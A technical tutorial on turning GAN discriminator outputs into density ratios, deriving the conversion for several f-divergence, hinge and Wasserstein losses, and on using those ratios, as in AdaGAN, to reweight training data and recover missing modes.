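# Density ratios from GAN discriminators and their use in reweighting training data

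## What a density ratio is and why a trainer would want one

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new examples, most often pictures, resembling a collection of real ones. It has two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a new example. The discriminator takes an example and outputs the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

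Training alternates between the two networks. It first adjusts the discriminator, whose output on x is D(x), to raise the average of log D(x) over real examples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. It then adjusts the generator to lower the second average, which means raising D(x) on generated examples. In the ideal limit, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything.

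Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many denoising steps, have since replaced GANs as the main image generators. They are slow to run, and *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes distilling them into GANs as a common remedy. In *ROAD*, for example, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained large text-to-image diffusion models against a discriminator to produce a picture in a single step, and got better image-quality scores than the many-step originals.

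A GAN can draw a sample in one pass through the generator, but it does not supply the probability of a given picture. Computing that probability would mean integrating over every list of random numbers that the generator turns into that picture, which nobody can do for a deep network. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call models "implicit" if they have a procedure for generating data but no usable formula for its density. So a trainer who suspects that the generator produces too few pictures of some kind cannot check by looking up their probability.

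### The density ratio

Write p for the density of the data and q for the density of the model, a density being the continuous counterpart of a probability. The density ratio is r(x) = p(x)/q(x), or how much likelier x is under the data than under the model. Suppose there are only three kinds of picture:

| Kind | Share of the data, p | Share of the model's samples, q | r = p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
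| Dogs | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Giraffes | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Cats | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |

The model produces dogs as often as they occur in the data, underproduces giraffes by a factor of four, and overproduces cats by a factor of four. Multiplying the model's share by the ratio gives the data's share (for giraffes, 10% × 4 = 40%), so p(x) = r(x)q(x) for every x. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan describe the ratio as the amount by which one must correct the model to match the data.

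In a real problem the trainer knows neither p nor q, but can still estimate the ratio by comparing samples from the two distributions, which is what a discriminator does. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a perfect discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which determines r(x). Actual discriminators only approximate this value, some of them badly.

A trainer can use the ratio to diagnose a generator's errors. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) applies a close variant of r to handwritten digits, celebrity faces and gut-microbiome measurements, and reports that even generators with realistic samples each differ from the data in their own way.

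A density ratio can also be used to improve a generative model that has already been trained. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to separate real images from the samples of a finished flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model. They then fine-tuned the flow model by reinforcement learning, with log r(x) as the reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting point. With the penalty at unit strength, the best possible model's density is proportional to q(x) times the exponential of the reward, which is q(x)r(x) = p(x), the density of the real data. On one model, SiT, the Fréchet inception distance (a gap between summary statistics of real and generated images, lower being better) fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Their discriminator worked on the features of a pretrained image encoder, so the method corrects only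 differences that show up in those features.

A trainer can also leave the finished model unchanged and use the ratio to change the next model's training data. This approach grew out of a particular failure of GANs.

### Missing modes

*AdaGAN* (Tolstikhin, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical model trained on many unlabelled animal pictures that produces impressive pictures of cats and dogs but none of giraffes. Giraffes are then a missing mode, a kind of example that is present in the data but that the model hardly ever produces. The ratio r is therefore very large on every giraffe in the training set.

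*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mode dropping, where the generator ignores whole subsets of the data, from mode collapse, where its output has little variety (in the extreme case, it produces only one image). The paper then uses the terms interchangeably, as most people do. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which every kind of image appears but with little variation within each kind, so that all the giraffes look nearly the same. The density ratio covers this case too, at least in principle, because it has a value for each image. It would be low for the giraffe that keeps recurring and high for the others.

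Real generators underproduce some kinds of content. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network to label every pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes with one of 336 object classes, then compared the totals. For a generator of church pictures, people, cars and fences covered fewer pixels than in the photographs. They then took individual photographs and searched for the closest match that the generator's later layers could produce. Large human figures were missing from the matches, rather than blurred or distorted. Looking at samples would not have exposed this, because the samples looked good. The generators in that study are old now, and even among them the newer ones did better. On bedrooms, the gap in object statistics was 428.4 for WGAN-GP and 22.6 for StyleGAN, which still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

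Part of the cause is how a generator learns. An overview, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), explains that the generator has no direct access to real images and learns only through the discriminator. Its loss includes the discriminator's scores on generated images only. If no generated image resembles a giraffe, the discriminator may score real giraffes at 0.99, but that score never enters the generator's update. Huang and colleagues add that the classic loss only requires the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones. When a single boundary separates them, the generator can satisfy its side of the loss by pushing all its samples just across that boundary, and nothing forces them to spread out.

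This suggests fixing the loss, and Huang and colleagues did. On Stacked MNIST, an artificial benchmark with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, a GAN with the classic loss and two stabilising penalties covered 693 kinds. With the same penalties and a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, it covered all 1,000. That loss is probably the first thing to try when training a GAN from scratch. But the test used small networks, and the kinds in real data are rarely equally common. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still lists mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training.

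Tolstikhin and colleagues changed the training data instead of the loss. A crude version of their idea is to delete all the cats and dogs by hand, train a second model on the remaining pictures so that it can only produce other animals, and draw samples sometimes from one model and sometimes from the other. To automate this, they replace deletion with continuous weights. They train a classifier to separate the real pictures from the output of all the models so far. The classifier should be confident about real giraffes, since there are no generated giraffes to confuse them with, and less confident about real cats and dogs. Its confidence determines each picture's weight, which is larger where r is larger and sets how often the picture appears in the next training run. The weights therefore use the high scores on real giraffes, which the generator's own loss didn't use. Because the weights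 act on the data, the next model doesn't have to be a GAN and could be a mixture of bell curves.

AdaGAN's formulas use the model's density divided by the data's, which is 1/r. Anyone who copies one of them without inverting the ratio will give the next model more cats.

### f-divergences

The ratio has a value for every x. To judge whether a model got better overall, a trainer wants one number, and the usual family of such numbers is the f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between data and model is the average of f(r(x)) over the model's samples:

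D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(p(x)/q(x))].

If the two distributions agree, r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) lists the common choices of f, three of which matter here.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, KL(p‖q), uses f(u) = u log u. With natural logarithms, f is 0 at the dogs' ratio of 1, 5.545 at the giraffes' ratio of 4, and −0.347 at the cats' ratio of 1/4. Weighting these values by the model's shares gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 5.545 − 0.4 × 0.347 = 0.416.

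The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), has f(u) = −log u. The values are 0, −1.386 and 1.386, and their average is again 0.416.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and averages the two results: ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). Its f is ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)], which comes to 0.482 for giraffes and 0.120 for cats, for an average of 0.096. (Nowozin and colleagues print f without the leading ½, which gives twice the divergence.)

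The two KL values agree only by an accident of the example. The model has swapped the shares of giraffes and cats, and any three outcomes with ratios of exactly 1, 4 and 1/4 have this symmetry, because both sets of shares must add up to one. Let the model lose its giraffes and make cats in their place, and the directions part:

| Model's shares (dogs / giraffes / cats) | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Jensen–Shannon |
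|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 10% / 40% | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.096 |
| 50% / 1% / 49% | 1.317 | 0.742 | 0.189 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | infinite | 0.805 | 0.211 |

KL(p‖q) grows without bound as q loses a mode of p, while KL(q‖p) levels off. In the last row, all of KL(q‖p)'s 0.805 comes from the surplus cats and none from the missing giraffes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693.

So the choice of f affects which mistakes a model makes when it cannot fit the data exactly. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several. The best fit under KL(p‖q) spread wide to cover the mixture, with a standard deviation of 1.83. The standard deviation was 1.75 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.63 under KL(q‖p).

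Goodfellow and colleagues showed that when the discriminator is perfect, the original GAN's generator loss equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4. This divergence alone doesn't explain missing modes, because in practice the discriminator is not perfect and most trainers use a different generator loss that gives stronger gradients early in training.

### Where the method came from

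Statisticians have used f-divergences since the 1960s, but these are hard to estimate from samples without first estimating both densities. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008; first versions 2007) turned the task into a convex optimisation problem. The method searches a family of functions for the one that maximises a certain difference of averages. The maximum estimates the divergence, and the maximising function gives the ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the GAN separately in 2014, as a game between two networks. In 2016 Nowozin and colleagues connected the two approaches by replacing Nguyen's family of functions with a neural network. They showed that a generator can be trained this way with any f-divergence, and recovered the original GAN as a special case. The same year, *Generative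 Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (Uehara, Sato and colleagues, 2016) recast GAN training as alternating between estimating r and using it to lower a divergence. AdaGAN, from January 2017, borrowed its reweighting from AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers and trains each new one mostly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

### The steps in order

The sequence below is AdaGAN's, except for step 5, which the published algorithm lacks.

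1. Train a first model on the data, with every example weighted equally.
2. Draw a large set of samples from that model or, in later rounds, from the mixture of all the models so far.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the real examples from those samples.
4. Convert the discriminator's output on each training example into a density ratio, using the formula that belongs to its training loss.
5. Check the discriminator before relying on the ratios, for instance by testing whether about 70% of the examples it scores at 0.7 are real.
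6. Choose the mixture weight β, the share of samples that the next model will supply in the combined model.
7. Turn the ratios into training weights, the probabilities with which the next training run will draw each example.
8. Train a new model on the data, drawn according to those weights.
9. Add the new model to the mixture with share β, leaving 1 − β to the earlier models together, and go back to step 2 for another round.

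## Converting discriminator outputs into density ratios

Step 4 uses the formula that matches the discriminator's training loss. We can derive it by finding the output that optimizes the loss at a single example x, then solving for the density ratio r.

### The original GAN loss

Written as an integral, the original discriminator's objective adds up p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) over every x. Suppose the network can take any value at one x regardless of its values elsewhere. The best D then maximises each term separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

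p/D − q/(1 − D) = 0, and so D = p/(p + q).

The second derivative, −p/D² − q/(1 − D)², is negative, so this is a maximum. Since 1 − D = q/(p + q), dividing one by the other gives

r = p/q = D/(1 − D).

In the example with three kinds of picture, giraffes have p = 0.4 and q = 0.1. A perfect discriminator outputs 0.8 for them, which gives a density ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. It outputs 0.2 for cats, which gives 1/4, and 0.5 for dogs, which gives 1. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan reach the same formula through Bayes' rule. If a fair coin decides whether to show a real or a generated picture, the probability that a given picture is real is r/(r + 1), where r = p/q.

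Most discriminators compute D from the raw output V with a sigmoid, D = 1/(1 + e^(−V)). Then D/(1 − D) = e^V, so V is the logarithm of the density ratio r. Computing r from V is better than computing it from D, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic D rounds to exactly 1 once V passes about 17, and D/(1 − D) then divides by zero.

The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that both densities are nonzero everywhere. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes this assumption because training might otherwise never visit some points, and the discriminator's behaviour there would be undefined. If the data include giraffes but the model never produces one, the objective at a giraffe is just p log D, which keeps rising as D approaches 1, and the ratio is infinite. The second assumption is that the network can take any value at any point. Real networks can't, and the next section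 covers the resulting errors.

### Any f-divergence

For other losses the argument needs the convex conjugate, f*(t) = sup over u of (ut − f(u)). For a convex f, taking the conjugate twice gives back f, so f(u) = sup over t of (tu − f*(t)). Put r(x) in place of u and average over the model's samples:

D_f(p‖q) = E_q[ sup over t of ( t r(x) − f*(t) ) ].

The supremum picks the best t separately for every x. Now replace it with a single function T(x), the output of a network. The network may miss the best t at some points, so the value can only fall. And since q(x)r(x) = p(x), the average of T(x)r(x) under q is the average of T(x) under p. This leaves

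D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f*(T(x))].

The right-hand side needs only samples from the two distributions, never their densities. Nowozin and colleagues train the discriminator to maximise it.

The best T follows from the same one-point argument. At a fixed x the objective is pT − q f*(T). Setting its derivative to zero gives p = q (f*)'(T), or

r = (f*)'(T).

Solving the same condition for T gives T = f'(r), because the derivatives of a convex function and its conjugate are inverses. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, compute ratios from a discriminator with r = (f*)'(T). Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, invert f', which gives the same result.

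Some conjugates are defined only for certain values of t, such as reverse KL, where t must be negative. A network's raw output V can be any number, so a final activation function maps V into the allowed range to produce T. The same V therefore gives different ratios under different activation functions, even when the divergence is the same.

### Six losses worked out

For example, the squared Hellinger distance has f(u) = (√u − 1)², so f'(u) = 1 − 1/√u. Setting f'(r) = T and solving for r gives r = 1/(1 − T)². Nowozin and colleagues use the activation T = 1 − e^(−V), so r = e^(2V). The other rows follow the same way.

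| Loss | f(u) | f*(t) | Activation: T = | Optimal T | r from V | r at V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | u log u | e^(t−1) | V | 1 + log r | e^(V−1) | 1 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | −log u | −1 − log(−t) | −e^(−V) | −1/r | e^V | 2.72 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)² | t²/4 + t | V | 2(r − 1) | 1 + V/2 | 1.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | t/(1 − t) | 1 − e^(−V) | 1 − 1/√r | e^(2V) | 7.39 |
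| Jensen–Shannon (doubled) | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | −log(2 − e^t) | log 2 − log(1 + e^(−V)) | log(2r/(1 + r)) | e^V | 2.72 |
| Original GAN | u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1) | −log(1 − e^t) | −log(1 + e^(−V)) | log(r/(1 + r)) | e^V | 2.72 |

In the last row, T is log D and −f*(T) is log(1 − D), so the bound becomes the original loss.

The last column shows that the same raw output converts to different density ratios under different losses. With the KL loss, an output of 1 means that an example is equally common in the data and the model. With Hellinger, it means that the example is more than seven times as common in the data as in the model. Applying e^V to the output of a KL discriminator makes every ratio 2.72 times too large. Applying it to the output of a Hellinger discriminator is worse because it replaces each ratio with its square root, so a true ratio of 16 becomes 4.

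Anyone who copies these formulas from the literature should know about a few errors and mismatches in print.

- Nowozin and colleagues print the Pearson divergence as the integral of (q − p)²/p. Their f gives q(p/q − 1)², which is (p − q)²/q. The paper has swapped the Pearson and Neyman integrals. Its f, f* and optimal T for Pearson agree with one another, and the table above follows them.
- The main text of the same paper has the activations −e^(−V) for reverse KL and 1 − e^(−V) for Hellinger. The supplement has −e^V and 1 − e^V. With the supplement's versions the ratios become e^(−V) and e^(−2V), so a high output marks an example that the model *over*produces. It pays to read the code.
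- The Jensen–Shannon row keeps the doubled f that Nowozin and colleagues print. Halving f halves T as well, and r as a function of V stays the same if the activation is also halved.
- The original GAN's f has f(1) = −log 4, not 0. Strictly, then, it defines no f-divergence, but a constant added to f doesn't affect f', so the ratio is unharmed.
- Verine and colleagues list the optimal T for the original GAN as p/(p + q). That is D, and T is its logarithm. Putting the giraffes' 0.8 into r = e^T/(1 − e^T) gives about −1.8, an impossible ratio, where log 0.8 gives the correct 4.

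A quick way to catch most such mistakes is to check that the average of p/q over the model's samples is 1, the integral of p. Verine and colleagues adjust their discriminator until its ratios meet this condition. In the running example, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1. Inverting the ratio gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.125. An average far from 1 can also come from a bad discriminator, so the test can detect a problem without identifying its cause.

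### Unequal numbers of real and generated examples

The derivation of D/(1 − D) gave real and generated examples equal say. Generated examples are nearly free, though, and a trainer may well use more of them. Let λ be the number of generated examples per real one. If the loss adds up over the pooled examples, each counting once, the objective at x becomes p log D + λq log(1 − D), and the best output is D = p/(p + λq). Solving for the ratio gives

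r = λ D/(1 − D), or log r = V + log λ.

*Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN* (Shen, Chen and Zhang, 2022) builds this correction into the loss, so that the network estimates log r directly. The correction can be large. With ten generated pictures per real one, a perfect discriminator gives a giraffe 0.4/(0.4 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.286. The uncorrected formula converts this to a ratio of 0.4, which makes giraffes appear overproduced. Multiplying by ten gives the correct ratio of 4.

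The correction to the density ratio depends on the total weight of the real and generated samples in the loss, which need not match the number of files on disk. Typical GAN code averages the loss separately over the real and generated halves of a batch, then adds the two averages. Each side then has the same total weight whatever its size, so correcting for unequal sample counts would introduce an error.

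### Choosing a loss to estimate the ratio

All six losses give the same r at their optimum. Their estimates differ short of the optimum, when data are finite and the network can't represent the true ratio.

Uehara and colleagues show that maximising the bound amounts to fitting a ratio. Let r̂ be the ratio that the current discriminator implies. The bound then falls short of the true divergence by

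E_q[ f(r) − f(r̂) − f'(r̂)(r − r̂) ],

a quantity called a Bregman divergence, which is zero only when r̂ = r. For small errors it is close to the average of ½ f''(r)(r̂ − r)². So f'', the second derivative, sets how heavily each loss punishes an error at a given ratio.

| Loss | Weight on an error in r, f''(r) | Weight on a percentage error in r, per real example |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 1/r | 1 |
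| Reverse KL | 1/r² | 1/r |
| Pearson | 2 | 2r |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/(2r√r) | 1/(2√r) |
| Jensen–Shannon and original GAN | 1/(r(1 + r)) | 1/(1 + r) |

Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, objects that almost all standard losses put more weight on small ratios than on large ones, although the large ones matter more in many applications. Under the original GAN loss, also called the logistic loss, an error of 0.1 on a giraffe with r = 4 counts 1/64 as much as the same error on a cat with r = 1/4. Zellinger derives losses whose weight rises with the ratio, for instance in proportion to r, r⁶ or e^(2r). He tested them on 484 tasks with text, images and body-sensor signals, using them to choose settings for models that must work on a new kind of data. The new losses gave the best average results, but none of the tasks involved a GAN.

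The first column overstates the objection for reweighting, because it averages absolute errors over the model's samples, where giraffes are rare by construction. A trainer who reweights real examples probably cares about percentage errors on those examples. By the weights in the second column, the KL loss weights all ratios equally, and the logistic loss favors small ratios only mildly, with a weight of 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for giraffes. The effect of an error also depends on how the ratios are used. AdaGAN's formulas use 1/r, which is almost the same for a ratio of 50 as for a ratio of 100.

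The losses also differ in variance, meaning how much the estimate would change with a fresh sample of the same size. Shen and colleagues compared the logistic loss, with its correction for λ, against the f-GAN losses for KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger. They assumed that the generator cannot match the data exactly, that the discriminator can represent the true log-ratio, and that the generated examples outnumber the real ones. Under these conditions, the logistic loss has the lowest variance in the limit of large samples. This is expected because logistic regression gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the log-ratio. As λ goes to infinity, the variance of the KL loss approaches that of the logistic loss, while the variances of the other three stay higher. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the logistic and Jensen–Shannon losses are identical.

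In terms of the estimated log-ratio L, the KL loss adds e^L for each generated example, and the reverse KL loss adds e^(−L) for each real one. The logistic loss adds log(1 + e^L) for each generated example and log(1 + e^(−L)) for each real one, and these terms grow only about linearly when L is large in magnitude. A generated image with L = 10 adds about 22,000 to the KL loss but about 10 to the logistic loss, so a few unusual images can dominate a KL or reverse-KL fit.

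Uehara and colleagues built GANs whose discriminator outputs the density ratio. With the Pearson loss, which contains no logarithm, training on small photographs ran for the full 40,000 epochs (passes through the data). With KL, it broke down between epochs 20,000 and 37,000 unless the learning rate was small, and reverse KL failed even sooner. One flaw of the Pearson loss is that its ratio, 1 + V/2, becomes negative when V drops below −2.

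Even then, Uehara and colleagues could only train these networks after bounding the output. When the last layer could produce any positive number, training did not work, so they used a sigmoid multiplied by two. This is fine for keeping a GAN stable but bad for reweighting, because no ratio can exceed 2 and the giraffes' 4 is out of reach. Another of their remedies loses less. It estimates the relative ratio p/(αp + (1 − α)q) for a small α, which can never exceed 1/α. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* takes its name from a ratio of this kind. If ρ is the relative ratio, the ordinary one is

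r = (1 − α)ρ/(1 − αρ).

With α = 0.2, giraffes have ρ = 4/(0.8 + 0.8) = 2.5, and the formula returns 4. With α = ½, the relative ratio is exactly 2D, so the ordinary discriminator also estimates a relative ratio. This helps explain why Poole and colleagues found it more stable to estimate a bounded function of the ratio, as the original GAN loss does, than to estimate the ratio directly.

The main difficulty, whatever the choice of f, is that large ratios are hard to estimate from any sample. Kitazawa's *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (2024) proves error bounds for all the common f-divergence losses, provided the estimator is smooth and its training is stopped early. The main term in the lower bound on the root-mean-square error is proportional to the square root of E_q[r²], which grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence. Since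 q(x)r(x) = p(x), E_q[r²] equals E_p[r], which by Jensen's inequality is at least e^KL(p‖q). The square root is therefore at least e^(KL(p‖q)/2), and this minimum rises about 400-fold when the divergence rises from 2 to 14. In Kitazawa's experiments on five-dimensional synthetic data, with divergences from 1 to 14, the root-mean-square error climbed steeply under two different losses, while the average absolute error rose only mildly.

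The error bounds also shrink only as N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions, so halving them takes 32 times as much data in five dimensions and 2^100 times as much in a hundred. KL(p‖q) is large at the missing modes that a trainer most wants to find, so the ratios there are best read as "much more than 1" rather than as precise numbers.

The logistic loss is a sensible default for reweighting because it has low variance, its output doesn't blow up, and its conversion is the simplest, e^V with a correction for λ. Other losses are most worth considering when the training weights are proportional to r itself, because errors in the largest ratios then become errors in the largest weights.

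### The generator can use a different loss

Getting good ratios doesn't require giving up a preferred generator loss. Poole and colleagues point out that r = (f*)'(T) turns the output of any discriminator of this type into an estimate r̂ of the density ratio, which is enough to compute any other f-divergence on generated samples. They train the discriminator with one function, f_D, and the generator with another, f_G, by minimising the average of f_G(r̂) over the model's samples. With the original GAN discriminator, r̂ = e^V, so the generator's loss on a sample is −V for reverse KL and Ve^V for KL.

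They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, always using the original discriminator loss. Generators that minimised strongly mode-seeking divergences, which tolerate missing modes, produced too many green and brown pictures and failed to cover the classes. Generators that minimised KL or squared Hellinger were more varied, with no visible loss of quality. The authors judged these results by eye and acknowledge that this is a problematic way to measure quality.

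The same algebra helps explain why GANs miss modes. The usual generator loss, the one with stronger gradients, trains the generator to maximise the average of log D on its samples. Poole and colleagues showed that this corresponds to f_G(u) = log(1 + 1/u), which differs from the Jensen–Shannon function. When they used it to fit one Gaussian to a mixture of two, the fit settled on the taller peak, and the loss was even more mode-seeking than reverse KL.

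Shen and colleagues propose a similar method from a statistical perspective, training the discriminator by logistic regression for every divergence. Only a scaling factor in the generator's gradient depends on the divergence. In simulations, their method sometimes had a much smaller variance than f-GAN. Uehara and colleagues also note that the discriminator and generator steps can use different divergences, as they do in the original GAN.

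For reweighting, the trainer can freeze the finished generator, discard its discriminator, and train a new logistic classifier on real images and fresh generated samples, as in step 3 of AdaGAN. The generator's loss then doesn't affect the density ratio formula, D/(1 − D). *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that many GAN variants use a different discriminator loss and may never reach the optimum that this formula assumes. Training a new classifier avoids that problem.

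### Losses outside the table

Before reusing an existing discriminator, a trainer needs to know whether its loss determines a density ratio. In most cases, the one-point argument is enough to decide this.

The least-squares GAN trains its discriminator D with a squared-error loss, usually with a target of 1 for real examples and 0 for generated ones. If p and q are the densities of real and generated data, the loss at each x is p(D − 1)² + qD², which is smallest at D = p/(p + q). The density ratio r = p/q is therefore D/(1 − D) at the optimum. However, D is not restricted to values between 0 and 1, and an output outside that range gives a negative ratio.

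The loss that Huang and colleagues used to cover all 1,000 kinds of Stacked MNIST also determines a ratio, up to a constant. It maximises the average log-sigmoid of V(x) − V(y) over pairs of a real x and a generated y. Take two pictures, a and b. The chance that a is the real one and b the generated one is proportional to p(a)q(b), and the reverse has p(b)q(a). By the same calculation as before, the best difference V(a) − V(b) is the log of the first over the second, which equals log r(a) − log r(b). So V is log r plus an unknown constant. The condition that r averages 1 over the model's samples fixes the constant: divide e^V by its average over generated pictures. (The loss's stabilising penalties pull V away from this optimum to some degree.)

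Under the hinge loss, a common choice for large image GANs, the optimal discriminator output V indicates only which density is larger, not their ratio. The loss is max(0, 1 − V) on real examples and max(0, 1 + V) on generated ones. For V between −1 and 1, the loss at a point x is p(1 − V) + q(1 + V) = (p + q) − V(p − q), which is linear in V. It is therefore smallest at V = 1 if p > q and at V = −1 if p < q. An example with r = 1.01 and one with r = 100 both get an output of 1. *KGAN* (2017) derives this result with the labels reversed, as the sign of the model's density minus the data's, so copying its version unchanged would swap the underproduced and overproduced images.

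If an objective is linear in a bounded discriminator output, the best discriminator shows only whether the density ratio r is above a threshold. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) analyses an objective of this kind whose output h lies between 0 and 1. It finds that the best h is 1 where the data's density, multiplied by the share of real examples in the mix, is at least the model's density multiplied by its share, and 0 elsewhere. The class sizes therefore set the threshold. The corresponding f-divergence is the total variation distance, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|. The slope of f is −½ for all u below 1 and ½ for all u above 1, so f' can't be inverted to recover r. Recovering r requires a strictly convex f, whose slope is different at every u.

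Trained hinge discriminators don't output exactly 1 and −1, so their scores may rank examples usefully. A later section describes an experiment that relied on such rankings. But no formula converts the scores into density ratios.

The Wasserstein GAN fails for a different reason. It calls its discriminator a critic and trains it to maximise E_p[T] − E_q[T]. At one x this is T(p − q), which has no maximum when p ≠ q. A Lipschitz constraint keeps the objective bounded by limiting how much the critic's output can change per unit of distance between examples. The best T at one point therefore depends on the densities nearby and on how far apart the two distributions are. Adding a constant to T does not change the objective, so a score of 0 has no special meaning.

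*GANs Settle Scores!* (Asokan, Srikanth and colleagues, 2023) shows that the optimal critic under a gradient penalty is a constant times the *difference* between the data and model densities, blurred by a smoothing function. This difference is a poor way to detect missing modes. For example, one kind of picture might make up 1% of the data and none of the model's samples, while another makes up 51% of the data and 50% of the samples. The difference is one percentage point for both, but the ratio of data to model is infinite for the first and 1.02 for the second.

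### Restoring a ratio to a Wasserstein critic

Wasserstein GANs are popular because they train stably, and Song and Ermon (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs*, looked for a way to keep that and still get a ratio. They put a weight s(x) on each generated example and write the objective as

E_p[T(x)] + E_q[f(s(x))] − E_q[s(x) T(x)].

Training minimises this over s for each critic T, then maximises the result over T. The result depends on which weights s are allowed. If s can be any non-negative function, the minimum of f(s) − sT is −f*(T), which gives the f-GAN objective. If s must be 1 everywhere, f(s) = f(1) = 0, leaving the Wasserstein objective E_p[T] − E_q[T]. Song and Ermon use a set between these two, consisting of non-negative weights whose average over the model's samples is 1, as it is for every true density ratio.

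For KL, with f(u) = u log u, the best weights have a closed form. Setting the derivative of s log s − sT to a constant, as the condition on the average requires, gives log s = T plus a constant. The average of 1 then fixes the constant:

s(x) = e^T(x) / E_q[e^T].

Substituting this back turns the objective into E_p[T] − log E_q[e^T]. Its derivative with respect to T at a single x is p − q e^T/E_q[e^T], which is zero when r = e^T/E_q[e^T]. So the weights the method computes along the way are its estimates of the density ratio. Adding a constant to T no longer changes these estimates, since it cancels between the numerator and denominator. Pearson's f also has a closed form, r = (T − E_q[T] + 2)/2, which is the Pearson row of the first table with E_q[T] subtracted from T. This form holds only if no ratio is negative.

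The change to a Wasserstein GAN takes a few lines of code. For each batch, the algorithm exponentiates the critic's scores on the generated images, divides them by their batch average, and weights those images by the results in both the critic's and the generator's updates. The batch average is a biased estimate of the average over the model's whole distribution, but Song and Ermon report that this made little difference to performance.

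The Lipschitz constraint still limits the ratios. Suppose the critic's output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the typical giraffe and the typical cat are one unit apart. Their true ratios, 4 and 1/4, differ by a factor of 16, but their scores can differ by at most 1, so the estimated ratios can differ by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72. Song and Ermon therefore call the critic's output an unnormalised and regularised log-ratio. Their published code also passes the scores through the hinge loss. The closed form holds for the plain objective, so it does not guarantee that the weights from this code equal r.

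Song and Ermon tested the ratios on synthetic two-dimensional data with a known density. They multiplied the model's density by the estimated ratio and plotted the product beside the data's density. The plots were comparable to those from an f-GAN with the KL loss, so the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly there. The new objective was also more stable. On CIFAR-10, with the large image model BigGAN, the plain KL f-GAN failed to train because the exponentials of very large scores overflowed. The new objective trained, and improved BigGAN's Fréchet inception distance from 9.51 to 9.17 with class labels and from 16.38 to 15.23 without them. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the improvement from 18.07 to 17.70 was smaller than the variation between runs. These scores measure the generator, and Song and Ermon left ratio estimation in high dimensions to future work, so their results don't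 show how accurate the ratios are on images.

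## Training and checking a discriminator for ratio estimation

The conversion formulas assume a discriminator whose output is optimal at every x. A real discriminator has limited size, training time and training examples. It may have memorised the training set, or the data and model distributions may overlap so little that no sample of reasonable size is enough to estimate the ratio. In both cases the training loss is low, so monitoring it alone won't expose the problem.

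### Reusing the GAN's discriminator or training a new one

A trained GAN already has a discriminator, and reusing it takes almost no extra work. In *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ghalebikesabi, Wilde and colleagues (2021) did so with one line of Python. They used it to correct synthetic data from GANs trained under differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about any one person. They also trained separate classifiers for the same purpose, which took under 90 seconds even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

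They weighted each synthetic record by its estimated ratio and measured the distance between the weighted records and real test data. These are the distances for a set of banknote measurements and two kinds of GAN (lower is better):

| GAN | No weights | Reused discriminator | New neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 0.475 | 0.338 | 0.091 |
| DPCGAN | 0.744 | 0.109 | 0.386 |

Both kinds of weight helped, and each gave the better result once. But the banknote dataset is small, and the privacy noise had degraded the reused discriminators, so these results are weak evidence about large image models.

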